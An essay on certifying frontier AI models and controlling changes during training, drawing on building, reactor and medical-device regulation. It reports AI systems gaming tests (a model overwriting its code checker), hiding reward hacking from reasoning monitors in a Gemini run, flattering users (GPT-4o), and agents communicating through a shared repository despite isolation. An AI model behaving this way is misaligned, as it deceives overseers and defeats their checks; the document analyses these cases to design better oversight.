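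Anthropic already uses tools of this kind to help monitor its models in use. According to Lindsey, the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A signatory could cite a clean internal inspection as supporting evidence, but should not use it as a substitute when the tests are doubtful.

### Software with a proof

For some ordinary software, a much stronger certificate is possible. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and the company Theorem announced in October 2026 that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Such work used to be very slow. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system.

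A proof of this kind starts from an exact statement, such as that a program will never read memory outside the area it has reserved. The proof derives this statement from the defined meaning of each instruction in the program, and a small checking program then examines every step. In one of the October projects, the proofs establish that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, which even a million successful tests could not establish.

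That proof does not cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs, and it is only as useful as the property someone chose to prove. Within those limits, a signatory could certify the outcome and expect any competent checker to agree.

Nobody can prove that a model meets a clause such as "be honest with users". A computer can follow every multiplication inside a language model, but a proof also needs a mathematical definition of honesty that covers all conversations, and no one has written one. This obstacle would remain even if AI systems became far better at writing proofs.

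Proofs could instead cover the software around the model. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards, relatively simple components that check what a complex system is about to do. A developer could build a guard that blocks the deletion of any file in a backup directory until a named person approves, and prove that the agent's commands cannot bypass it. An engineer could then justifiably sign off on the guard, whatever the model had learned in training.

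A guard works only for hazards that its designers anticipated. When OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate through a shared software repository in July 2026, even a flawless proof that they were isolated would have helped only if it had covered that repository. Guards also cannot judge everything a model writes. They can recognise a deletion command, for example, but they cannot reliably tell whether medical advice is misleading. For frontier AI, proof can therefore certify only narrow claims about particular dangerous actions, though these certificates could be valuable for agents that control important systems.

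### What a process-only signature would assert

Supporters of licensing can reply that an AI signatory, like a doctor or an architect, should certify only that the work was done carefully, not how the model will behave in future.

This reply is largely right, and it describes something a professional could honestly sign. The signatory would identify the checkpoint, system prompt and settings, and state that qualified people had run the planned tests and that the report included the failures. They would also certify that they had responsible control over the safety work and had disclosed any known departure from the company's framework. A board could check each statement against records and punish the signatory if one was false. The table compares these statements with broader claims.

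| Claim | Available evidence | Could a signatory certify it in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| The team tested this exact checkpoint | A digital fingerprint of the weights | Yes |
| The team ran the planned tests and reported every result | Test plans and logs | Yes |
| A guard blocks a particular dangerous command | A formal proof | Yes, under stated assumptions |
| The model rarely fails on tasks like those tested | Test results | Only with the effect of test awareness disclosed |
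| The model follows its whole behaviour specification | Tests and partial internal inspection | No |
| The model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk | Estimates and judgement | Only as an opinion |

The comparison with medicine has a weakness. People trust good medical practice partly because trials have shown that many treatments improve patients' chances. Regulators also require evidence of a new drug's results before approving it, however competent its makers are. A frontier model resembles the drug at least as much as the doctor, but nobody has yet shown that models which go through a particular assessment process cause fewer serious incidents than other models.

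Careful paperwork can even hide danger. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japanese nuclear regulation before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. It found that serious problems persisted beneath formal compliance because people avoided "uncomfortable knowledge". To guard against this, signatories could be required to list the strongest unresolved reasons to think the model unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby already ask for something similar in assurance cases, whose writers must record each doubt and either refute it or accept it as a remaining risk.

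The FRONTIER Act uses both kinds of certificate. The lead assessment partner's certificate on each report concerns process, but the partner must also sign a later opinion on whether the developer's corrective actions are adequate, which is a judgement about the outcome. The bill calls this opinion a "professional judgment", yet the IVO could lose its licence over a model that fell short even if no competent assessor could have known.

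Congress could remove this mismatch by making careless or dishonest assessment the ground for revoking a licence, and a model's failure a reason to investigate. The IVO would then answer for work it controlled. It would still have to defend its methods after a failure, and the developer would remain responsible for the model.

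## How buildings, reactors and medical devices handle changes after approval

A certificate for one checkpoint covers a model that the developer may replace within weeks. Building designs also keep changing long after the architect has sealed the drawings, for example because the ground is softer than expected, a supplier stops making a window, or the client wants another bathroom. Regulators therefore need rules, called change control, on which changes to an approved design need fresh approval, who must give it, and what work must wait for it. Nuclear and medical device regulators have developed versions of these rules for products that change much more often than buildings do.

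### How drawings change during construction

Suppose the owner of the six-storey apartment block wants larger windows on the third floor. The architect revises the affected sheets, outlines the altered areas, adds a revision number and date, and reseals them. If the new windows differ from what the building department approved, the International Building Code requires the owner's team to submit the amended documents for approval. The contractor has to keep track of which revision of each sheet is current, because it is easy to build from an old one by mistake.

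The sealed drawings rarely show how to make every piece. A steel fabricator prepares shop drawings, which show where to cut, drill and join the steel, and the designers review them before work begins. The designers usually check only whether the shop drawings fit the design, and the stamp that records their review is not a professional seal. Fabricators often suggest easier ways to make something, so a shop drawing can change the design while appearing only to add detail.

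Officials can also issue a permit before the design is complete. Specialist suppliers often design the sprinklers, prefabricated stairs or roof trusses later. Under the International Building Code, the lead design professional must list these unfinished designs in the permit application, review each one when it arrives and pass it to the building official. Nobody may install a part until the official approves its design.

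When construction ends, the contractor's notes on what changed go into record drawings. Architects commonly decline to guarantee these drawings, since they did not watch all the work. The drawings still matter because an engineer who wants to remove a wall 20 years later needs to know what the contractor actually built.

### England's three classes of change

England has had a stricter system for tall residential buildings since October 2023. It covers buildings that are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high and contain at least two residential units, according to the consultancy Wilkins Safety (2023). Under *The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023*, the client must submit a change control plan with the original application. The Building Safety Regulator therefore approves both the design and the procedure for changing it.

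Before anyone carries out a change, the client must ensure that the affected documents have been revised and the change has been recorded in a log kept by the main contractor. The entry must state the reason for the change, its class, who advised on it, and how the building will still comply with the regulations. The client's other duties depend on the class.

| Class | Examples | Before the work starts |
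|---|---|---|
| Recordable | Swapping one product for another that meets the same specification, where the approved documents specified a class of product | Log entry and revised documents only |
| Notifiable | The layout of a flat; openings for pipes and cables; a different product with the same or a better fire classification | The client must also notify the regulator, but need not wait for approval |
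| Major | Structural design or loading; the external wall; staircases and escape routes; a product with a worse fire classification | The regulator must approve the change within six weeks of receiving a valid application, or longer if the client agrees in writing |

These classes depend mostly on which part of the building a change affects. A change to the structural loading is major even if the engineer is certain it makes the building stronger. This delays some harmless changes, but people whose project is behind schedule cannot avoid review by persuading themselves that a change is safe.

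The client's team classifies each change first and could still put it in the wrong class. The regulator can specify that a type of change on a particular project is notifiable or major. But it receives no notice of recordable changes, so it might not discover until much later that a change was wrongly classed as recordable.

Six weeks is a long delay on a building site. A client who leaves a related major change out of an application must wait for the decision on that application before submitting another, so two rounds could take 12 weeks. This gives clients a strong reason to settle the design early. If they can't, they can apply for approval in stages, with full plans for the first stage and a summary of the rest.

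### The Hyatt Regency walkways

The change that led to the Hyatt Regency collapse in Kansas City would be a major change under the English rules. In 1979 it passed through review as part of a set of shop drawings.

The hotel's lobby had a walkway at the fourth floor and another directly below it at the second floor. In the approved design, six long steel rods hung from the roof and passed through both walkways. At each level, a nut and washer on the rod held up a hollow steel beam that supported the walkway.

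In the approved design, the fourth-floor and second-floor walkways each put a load P on the same rod through separate connections. The top of the rod carried 2P, but each connection carried only P.

The steel fabricator, Havens, had trouble making this arrangement and proposed two sets of shorter rods, one running from the roof to the fourth-floor beams and the other from those beams down to the second-floor walkway. The lower walkway now hung from the upper one, so the fourth-floor connection had to carry 2P. Similarly, if two people are hanging from a rope and the lower one lets go and grabs the other's ankles, the rope carries the same weight, but the upper person's grip has to hold twice as much.

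Federal engineers tested parts recovered from the wreckage and also tested copies of the connection until they failed. The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) gives the results in kips, or thousands of pounds of force. The expected strength is the design load multiplied by 1.67, the lowest safety factor that applied under the building code.

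| Fourth-floor connection | One continuous rod, as approved | Two rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 20.3 kips | 40.7 kips |
| Strength expected under the code | 33.9 kips | 68 kips |
| Estimated actual strength | About 20.5 kips | About 18.6 kips |
| Actual strength as a share of expected | About 60% | About 27% |

The two walkways could barely support their own weight from the day the builders finished them. The Bureau estimated that at most 63 people were on them when they fell on 17 July 1981. The most heavily loaded connection was carrying about 21.4 kips, of which 18.9 came from the walkways' own weight.

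The original design also fell well short of the code, although the Bureau concluded that it would have held the crowd that evening. A reviewer who compared the new arrangement with the approved one could have noticed that the load on the connection had doubled, but would have had to check the connection against the code to find that the approved design was also too weak.

### How the change passed review

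Jack Gillum's seal was on the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan, an engineer at Gillum's firm, ran the project under him. *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (Smith, 1988), the Missouri Court of Appeals opinion, describes how they let the change through. Duncan testified that he had expected Havens to design the connections. Havens thought the engineers had already designed them, because the drawings presented them that way. Apparently, nobody calculated whether the connection would hold.

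When the shop drawings came back for review, a technician at the firm asked Duncan about the change from one rod to two. Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". An architect also asked him whether the new arrangement was sound, and Duncan said it was. The firm's own procedures required a detailed check of connections like these, but Duncan and Gillum approved the drawings without one. The contractor and the architect also stamped them.

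Better site inspection would probably not have helped. The Bureau found that the finished walkways generally matched the shop drawings, so an inspector would have found the rods where the drawings showed them. It also found that poor workmanship played no significant part in the collapse.

The engineers had one more chance to find the error when the atrium roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship. The owner paid the firm an additional fee to check the design of the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The firm checked only the roof steel but reported that the suspended walkways were satisfactory.

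### Who was responsible

Missouri's registration board filed a complaint against Duncan, Gillum and their firm in February 1984. After 27 days of hearings, a state commission found both engineers guilty of gross negligence and misconduct, and held the firm responsible for their actions. The board revoked all three licences, and the Court of Appeals upheld the decision in 1988.

The engineers argued that structural engineers customarily let fabricators design connections. Judge Smith held that custom was no defence, because Missouri's licensing statute made the engineer responsible for the connections no matter who designed them. The statute exempted the fabricator's employees from licensing, so the board could not discipline them, and he thought it inconceivable that legislators had meant to let engineers pass responsibility to such people. His ruling was stricter than the customary standard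 of care, under which evidence of common practice might have helped the engineers.

Gillum also argued that he should not lose his licence for Duncan's failures. But the statute makes an engineer who seals any document for a project responsible for all the engineering on it, unless he attaches a signed and sealed statement excluding particular documents. Gillum attached no such statement, so he was responsible for a change made after he applied his seal, as well as for his own failure to review the original drawing.

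The court added that the engineers would have been subject to discipline even if the walkways had never fallen. But the board learned of the change only after the collapse had killed 114 people.

### Changing a reactor without prior approval

Nuclear plants run for decades, and their operators regularly replace pumps, rewrite procedures and update control systems. If the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to approve every change, it would spend much of its time on trivial ones. A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, lets operators make many changes without NRC approval.

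The rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, starts from the plant's final safety analysis report. This document describes the plant, the accidents that could happen there, and the methods engineers used to analyse them. An operator needs the NRC's approval for any change that would alter the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence. It also needs approval if the change would do any of the following:

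1. Cause more than a minimal increase in how often an accident already analysed in the report would occur.
2. Cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions.
3. Cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an accident already analysed.
4. Cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction.
5. Create the possibility of a type of accident that the report does not cover.
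6. Create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from those in the report.
7. Exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that contain radioactive material, such as the metal tubes around the fuel.
8. Depart from the report's methods of analysis, unless the new results are essentially the same or more cautious, or the NRC has approved the new method for that purpose.

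The operator applies these tests itself, as an NRC staff paper (1997) explains. The operator must record why the change did not need approval and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The agency may therefore learn about a change two years after it was made.

The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) revised the criteria. Before then, almost any increase in the probability of an accident could trigger a review, so allowing "minimal" increases gave operators more freedom. NRC-endorsed industry guidance partly defines "minimal" in numbers. For example, a change may generally raise the calculated radiation dose from an accident by up to a tenth of the gap between the current figure and the legal limit. If the current figure is 10 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and the limit is 25, the change may raise it to 11.5.

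Minimal increases can add up. Under the rule, the safety report includes earlier changes, so an operator compares each new change with the already altered plant. The guidance generally treats a 10% rise in the frequency of an accident as minimal, but eight such rises would more than double the frequency. The NRC has to notice the cumulative increase from the operator's reports and its own inspections.

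The tests also depend on the quality of the analysis behind them. At the San Onofre plant in California, the operator installed new steam generators in 2010 and 2011, largely without prior approval of their design. In January 2012, a tube leaked in a generator that had run for less than a year. Steam had moved faster than the supplier's computer model predicted, making tubes vibrate and rub against each other. The operator closed the plant for good in 2013. Critics argued that the operator should have applied for approval, but the NRC might have missed the error too if it had relied on the same model.

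On 1 July 2026, the NRC proposed a package of 17 reforms, according to Power Magazine. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would give operators more freedom by changing 10 CFR 50.59 in two ways. Operators could use calculated risk figures to show that an increase in the frequency of an accident or the likelihood of a malfunction was minimal. They could also change their methods of analysis without approval if they had an acceptable programme for validating their models and measuring the uncertainty in them. The NRC does not appear to have finalised the proposal by early December. The first major reactor rule it completed under the same executive order was a different one, according to *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026), published in October.

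The freedom to change methods seems the riskier of the two. An operator uses those methods to apply most of the other tests, so an error in a new method could make several unsafe changes look minimal. At San Onofre, a single faulty model ruined new equipment.

### Medical devices that keep learning

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medical software that learns from data. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining the software may well be such a change. Repeated reviews would discourage manufacturers from improving a device as they collected more data.

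The FDA handles some changes to medical devices through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes when it first submits the device, and the FDA reviews them along with the device. If the FDA agrees, the manufacturer can later make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan. The plan therefore sets a pre-approved range of changes, each of which must pass specified tests. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over such plans in December 2022. The agency finalised its guidance for AI-enabled software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

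Under the guidance, a plan has three parts. The first describes the planned modifications, which must be specific enough to test and must keep the device within its intended use. It also says whether the manufacturer will make each change by hand or the software will update automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

The second part is the modification protocol, in which the manufacturer sets out how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the new version, and deliver the update to users. The manufacturer must keep the test data separate from the training data, decide in advance what result counts as a pass, and keep any version that fails from reaching patients.

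The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each modification, including the risk that the device will work worse for some groups of patients. It also covers how the modifications might affect one another and how the protocol would control the risks.

A 2019 FDA discussion paper that led to this approach gave the example of software for intensive care. The software analyses a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer expects to retrain it to reduce false alarms without missing more real emergencies.

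Suppose the authorised version detects 92% of real emergencies, and the plan requires every new version to detect at least as many while giving fewer false alarms. The manufacturer can send a version that detects 94% with fewer false alarms straight to hospitals, but not one that detects 90%, however many false alarms it eliminates. If the manufacturer finds that the software can predict an emergency 15 minutes ahead, it must return to the FDA before offering this feature, because doctors would use a prediction differently from an alarm and the FDA has not reviewed that use.

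Manufacturers have used such plans. In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, along with a plan for future modifications to it.

A badly designed plan could let a device get steadily worse. If the plan allowed each version to detect one percentage point fewer emergencies than the last, ten updates could reduce detection from 92% to 82% even though every update passed. The manufacturer can prevent this by comparing every update with the version the FDA originally authorised.

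The test data also have to be large and varied enough to reveal a problem. With 500 real emergencies in the test set, an estimate of 92% would have a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points, so the manufacturer could not reliably distinguish it from 90%. With 5,000, the margin would fall to about 0.75 points. Even a large test set would reveal little about children if it contained only adults.

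### A baseline, a classification and a test

All of these systems need a baseline, the approved version that people compare changes with. In England, each properly revised document becomes the new baseline, and the log records the changes. The baseline must also be sound. At the Hyatt Regency, it was clear which design the city had approved, but nobody had shown that its connections were strong enough.

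Someone also has to classify each change before making it, and the three regulators set different criteria. In England, the client's team asks which part of the building the change affects. This takes little analysis but sends many harmless changes for review. A reactor operator asks what the change would do. More harmless changes can then go ahead without review, but the operator must get the analysis right before it knows whether it needs approval. A device manufacturer asks whether the change is in its plan. This is probably the easiest question to answer, but the plan excludes any improvement the manufacturer did not foresee. Duncan applied none of these criteria when he judged the new rods by how similar they looked to the old ones.

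The hardest requirement to meet is a test that would reveal the harm. Structural engineers could have calculated the load on the walkway connection in minutes, and a laboratory could have measured its strength. The intensive care software can be checked against records of real emergencies. San Onofre's engineers had a model that gave the wrong answer, and careful paperwork could not make up for that. A regulator that approves a range of changes without a reliable test relies on whoever makes them to notice the dangerous ones.

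## Signing a specification that changes during training

An architect who revises a drawing knows that the design has changed. AI developers usually know this too when they edit a reward rule or a system prompt, and they could log and classify those edits much as regulators require for buildings, reactors and medical devices. But training also changes a model when nobody has revised anything, and a signatory would have to take responsibility for both kinds of change.

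### What changes and who decides

During a training run, engineers change the data, the reward rules and the graders. They might remove a batch of documents found to contain the answers to a test, or reduce the reward for long answers because the model has started to pad them. Replacing a grader with a newer model can alter thousands of scores even if the written rules stay the same. Engineers and their team leads probably make most of these decisions themselves, sometimes several in a day. Leading developers do not publish how many such changes they make during a run.

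Developers revise their behaviour specifications less often, but after release a company can edit a system prompt in minutes or retrain the model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in the year after its May 2024 launch. It often tested many small adjustments separately before combining them into one updated model and evaluating the result.

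### A model can change while its specification stays the same

Suppose a specification tells a model to solve coding problems honestly, and the developer rewards the model for code that passes a set of tests. The model can learn to cheat without anyone changing the specification. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, can learn within about 100 training steps to overwrite the function that checks its code.

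The mismatch can also arise when the specification changes but the model does not. If a company publishes a new specification on Monday, the model people use on Tuesday was usually trained on the old one. A certificate that the model meets "the current specification" could therefore become false even though the weights are identical. A usable certificate would have to identify both the checkpoint and the version of the specification.

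Building law has no close counterpart to a model that changes while its specification stays the same. A contractor can depart from the drawings, but an inspector can measure the departure, and a correctly installed beam stays the same beam while work continues on other floors. Buildings do deteriorate, and New York City requires owners of buildings taller than six storeys to have the outside walls inspected every five years. But training can change a model's behaviour in an afternoon, so someone has to keep testing the model as well as logging revisions to the documents.

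### GPT-4o: an intended change that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new, noticeably more sycophantic version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the specification was sound and the model had moved away from it.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI had also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

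OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update had generally looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers had thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test that could block a launch measured it.

The user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up ratings, which the new reward had trained the model to earn. If people enjoy flattery, a more flattering model will do well in such a trial, and nobody can tell from the trial that anything is wrong.

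OpenAI then had to decide whether to launch the model, given good test results but uneasy testers. In its account, OpenAI wrote "we decided to launch the model" without naming anyone who approved it. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was misbehaving. It edited the system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

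A required signature might not have stopped the launch. A signatory who certified only that the team had run the planned tests and reported the results could honestly have signed, even though the plan lacked the test that mattered. Approving the update may also have met the customary standard of care, since other developers relied on similar evidence.

A certificate that required the signatory to list the strongest unresolved reasons for concern might have helped. The signatory would have had to write down the testers' unease and sign below it. That would have made the unease harder to overrule, and someone might have asked for another week of testing. But the unease was vague, and a reasonable signatory could still have approved the update.

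OpenAI has since committed to explicitly approving a model's behaviour before each launch and to adding sycophancy tests. It said it would block a launch over problems such as deception or personality, even if it could not measure them exactly and user trials looked good. These commitments come close to a professional's signature, but OpenAI did not say who would give the approval, and that person would have no professional licence that could be revoked.

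OpenAI also admitted that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It had wrongly classified the change as minor, much as the Hyatt engineer did in believing that two rods were basically the same as one. OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". This warning is useful, but if reviewers treat every edit as a big launch, they will have little time for the dangerous ones.

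### Grok: an unauthorised change

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X, including some about baseball. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not publicly name the person.

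It was the second such incident in three months. In February, an employee had instructed Grok, apparently without approval, to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

xAI already had a review rule, and a rule that someone must sign would have been just as easy to ignore. A signature would have stopped the change only if the computers running Grok had enforced it. The signatory would use a secret key to sign the prompt's digital fingerprint, and the servers would check that signature before loading the prompt. If anyone altered a single character, the fingerprint would no longer match and the servers would keep using the old version.

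A building department does something similar when it rejects unsealed drawings. But the department is independent of the owner, whereas xAI controls its own servers and could switch off the check. Requiring two people to approve any change to the checking software would stop one employee from acting alone, but not an executive who could order both of them to agree.

The check would also need an emergency route for changes like the quick edit OpenAI made to the system prompt to reduce the harm from GPT-4o. Staff on duty could be allowed to restore any previously signed version immediately. For new wording, they could get a signature from whoever was on call and a fuller review the next day. Reversing a change is easier with an AI system than with a building, because a company that keeps its old checkpoint and prompt can return to them within hours, although it cannot undo what the system has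 already told people or done.

### Google: an accidental change

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. This gave the model a reason to stop mentioning reward hacking, whether or not it stopped doing it.

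Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that hacking-related words in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent over the course of training. Meanwhile, features of its solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

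These percentages are easier to compare as counts. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a fixed set of tasks at the start, and that the features of its solutions accurately indicate how many it took later.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | About 89 | About 80 |
| Not mentioned | About 11 | About 46 |

Under these assumptions, a monitor that read the reasoning would have found about a tenth fewer shortcuts, even though the real number had risen by a quarter. A cruder monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a 61% improvement.

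Google found good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, these mentions stayed roughly constant. Google describes the affected run as small and "not part of any production model", so this failure of change control did not reach customers.

A signature on the written plan would not have prevented it. Dragan and Popa explain that Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A signatory could have read the plan, agreed with it and signed in good faith. An honest change log would have had no entry for the change, because nobody had made it knowingly.

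A fairly simple test of the running system might have caught the error. An engineer could give the grader two answers with identical final code, one whose reasoning admits a shortcut and one whose reasoning omits it. If the penalty applies only to the code, both should get the same score. A lower score for the honest answer would show that the reasoning was affecting the reward. A signatory could require this test before the run and after every change to the grading software. Like a site inspection, it would compare what the engineers built with what they meant to build.

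### When the law counts a change as significant

Legislation on frontier models has begun to define which changes matter. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, separately defines changes to a model and changes to a developer's safety framework.

A "substantial modification" is a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill's examples are adding a feature, letting customers fine-tune the model, and releasing its weights. By the time it deploys the modified model, the developer must publish a report on it, including any risk assessments it carried out under its framework.

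A "material modification" is a significant change to the framework, including to how the developer assesses, reduces or manages catastrophic risk. For example, a large developer that raised the threshold at which it considers a model dangerous would have 30 days after the change to publish a justification. In England, by contrast, the owner of a tall block of flats needs approval before making a major change.

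The government would have 180 days after the bill became law to write criteria for both kinds of modification. The developer would also have to explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so it would classify its own changes first.

Neither definition fits the three incidents well. It is hard to argue that the GPT-4o update, which changed the model's personality, or the change to Grok's prompt required an assessment of catastrophic risk. Google's affected run did not change how any model was deployed. These omissions are understandable in a bill about catastrophes, but a licensing law that borrowed its definitions would let a signatory ignore the kinds of change that have already gone wrong.

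The bill also leaves unclear how to classify ordinary retraining. A developer that gives a released model another month of post-training might describe the result as a new model, a substantial modification or neither. The definition refers to how the model is deployed, but retraining can make a model more dangerous even if the company deploys it as before. The coming criteria should therefore cover changes in capability and behaviour as well as new features.

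The bill is stricter about emergency orders. Unless it provides otherwise, an order suspending a model also covers any version made by altering the model's weights, including by fine-tuning it or merging it with another model, so a developer could not escape the suspension by briefly retraining the model and renaming it. The order also covers later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs.

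The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, separately from general-purpose models. The provider of a high-risk system must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements, and must normally repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in that assessment do not count. A company could therefore retrain a hiring tool every month within documented limits without a new assessment, much as a manufacturer can update medical software under an approved plan.

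Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, whether a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties depends on how much computing power the modification uses. The indicative threshold is one-third of the computing power used to train the original, so if the original took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁶. Regulators can estimate the computing power used fairly easily, but it is a poor measure of danger, because removing a model's refusals may take a tiny fraction of that amount and rewriting its system prompt takes none.

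The original developer has a different test, because everything it builds from one large training run counts as the same model. Under the EU Code of Practice, it must update its report to regulators if a change materially undermines its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish the update before putting the changed model on the market. This test comes closest to what a signatory needs, because it depends on whether the earlier safety argument still holds. But the developer has to notice when the argument no longer holds, and Google could not have done that from its plan alone.

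### A 12-week run with 480 changes

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A developer plans 12 weeks of post-training and expects its engineers to make 480 changes, or 40 a week. It sorts the changes into three classes modelled on the English building rules.

| Class | Number | Examples | Before the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 408 | Fixing a data-loading error; adding more examples of an approved kind | The team makes a log entry |
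| Notified | 58 | Rewording a grader's instructions; tightening a data filter | The team also tells the reviewer, but need not wait |
| Major | 14 | Adding a reward based on user ratings; loosening a filter on dangerous biology; changing a root-level rule | The reviewer must approve it, which takes six weeks |

Only about 3% of the changes need approval. But if the reviewer considers them one at a time, the 14 approvals, at six weeks each, take 84 weeks, seven times as long as the training run.

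Parallel reviews would help less than they appear to, because each change would still wait six weeks, half the run. If the team proposes major changes at regular intervals, seven of the 14 approvals will arrive after training has finished. Engineers would respond by guessing in advance which changes they might want, or by describing major changes as minor ones.

Suppose the reviewer approves a range of changes before the run begins. It might let engineers raise the weight of user ratings to at most 10% of the total reward, provided that the new checkpoint is no more sycophantic than the original baseline on a fixed test. They could tighten the biology filter but not loosen it. Nine of the 14 major changes stay within the range and go ahead once they pass their tests. The other five need individual approval, and a signatory must also approve the final checkpoint.

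If each of these six reviews takes one week, they take six weeks in total instead of 84. The five reviews during training can overlap with other work, so only the final one has to delay the release, and the model would be ready after 13 weeks. Even if the company stopped training for every review, the model would be ready after 18.

The reduction comes partly from assuming that a review takes one week instead of six. To review a change that quickly, a reviewer would need to know the run already, have continuous access to its records, and have evaluators ready to test the change when it arrived. Approving the range might also take several weeks, although this could happen while the developer prepares the data.

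Sorting errors would still be a serious problem. If the team misclassified just 1% of the 466 changes it labelled as recorded or notified, about five major changes would go ahead without approval, as many as the reviewer would examine individually. A random check of 50 log entries would have about a 43% chance of including at least one of the five, and the reviewer would have to check about 170 to raise that chance to 90%. Software could help by flagging any edit to a reward file or a data filter, whatever class the engineer chose.

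Testing each change separately would not be enough either. OpenAI's experience suggests that combinations matter, since its April changes had looked beneficial individually. But no team could test every pair, because 480 changes produce 480 × 479 ÷ 2 = 114,960 of them. It is more practical to test the combined checkpoint regularly against the original baseline, perhaps once a week, and to keep earlier checkpoints so that the team can find which changes caused a problem.

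One person could just about follow a run of this size. At 15 minutes per change, reading all 480 would take 120 hours, or ten hours a week, which is compatible with responsible control as architects understand it. If AI agents made ten times as many changes, reading them all would take 100 hours a week. The signatory would then have to delegate most of the reading and would need a reliable way to choose which changes to examine personally.

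### What the signature should cover

A signature could cover the initial specification, the procedure for changing it, each checkpoint, or the released model, but none of these would cover everything.

| Signature on | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The initial specification | Rules that contradict each other or that nobody can test | Later changes, and a model that fails to learn the rules |
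| The change procedure | Changes without approval, and skipped tests | Changes nobody noticed, and harms the agreed tests do not measure |
| Each checkpoint | A model that has moved away from its specification | Changes to the system prompt, filters and tools |
| The released model | Faults in the exact combination that customers receive | Harm inside the company before release, and edits afterwards |

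A signature on the initial specification most resembles an architect's seal, but it would have made no difference in any of the three incidents. Its main value would be that contradictions are easier to fix before training than to discover in a finished model.

Signing every checkpoint would take too long if each signature required a full review. If the developer saves a checkpoint every six hours, a 12-week run produces 336. If a thorough evaluation takes three days, the developer would have to run 12 evaluations at once to keep up. Most of the effort would be wasted, because most of those checkpoints will never be used outside the training system.

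It would probably be most practical for the signatory to sign the change procedure before the training run, then sign particular checkpoints when more people or computer systems are about to depend on them. The signatory would approve one checkpoint for use inside the company, perhaps another for outside testers, and the final one for release. Later edits to the system prompt, filters, tools or settings would need a new signature unless they stayed within a pre-approved range.

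Under this arrangement, someone would have had to approve the combined GPT-4o model, but the sycophancy would have been caught only if there was a suitable test for it. In the Grok case, the servers would have had to check the signature. Google's procedure would have needed to include the test with two versions of the reasoning. Once the profession knew about these incidents, a signatory could reasonably be disciplined for approving a procedure that lacked such obvious checks.

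Approval for internal use matters because a developer's staff may work with a model long before customers do. They may also give the model access to things no customer would have, such as the company's source code or the computers that train its successor. A signature on the released model comes too late to prevent any harm from this earlier use.

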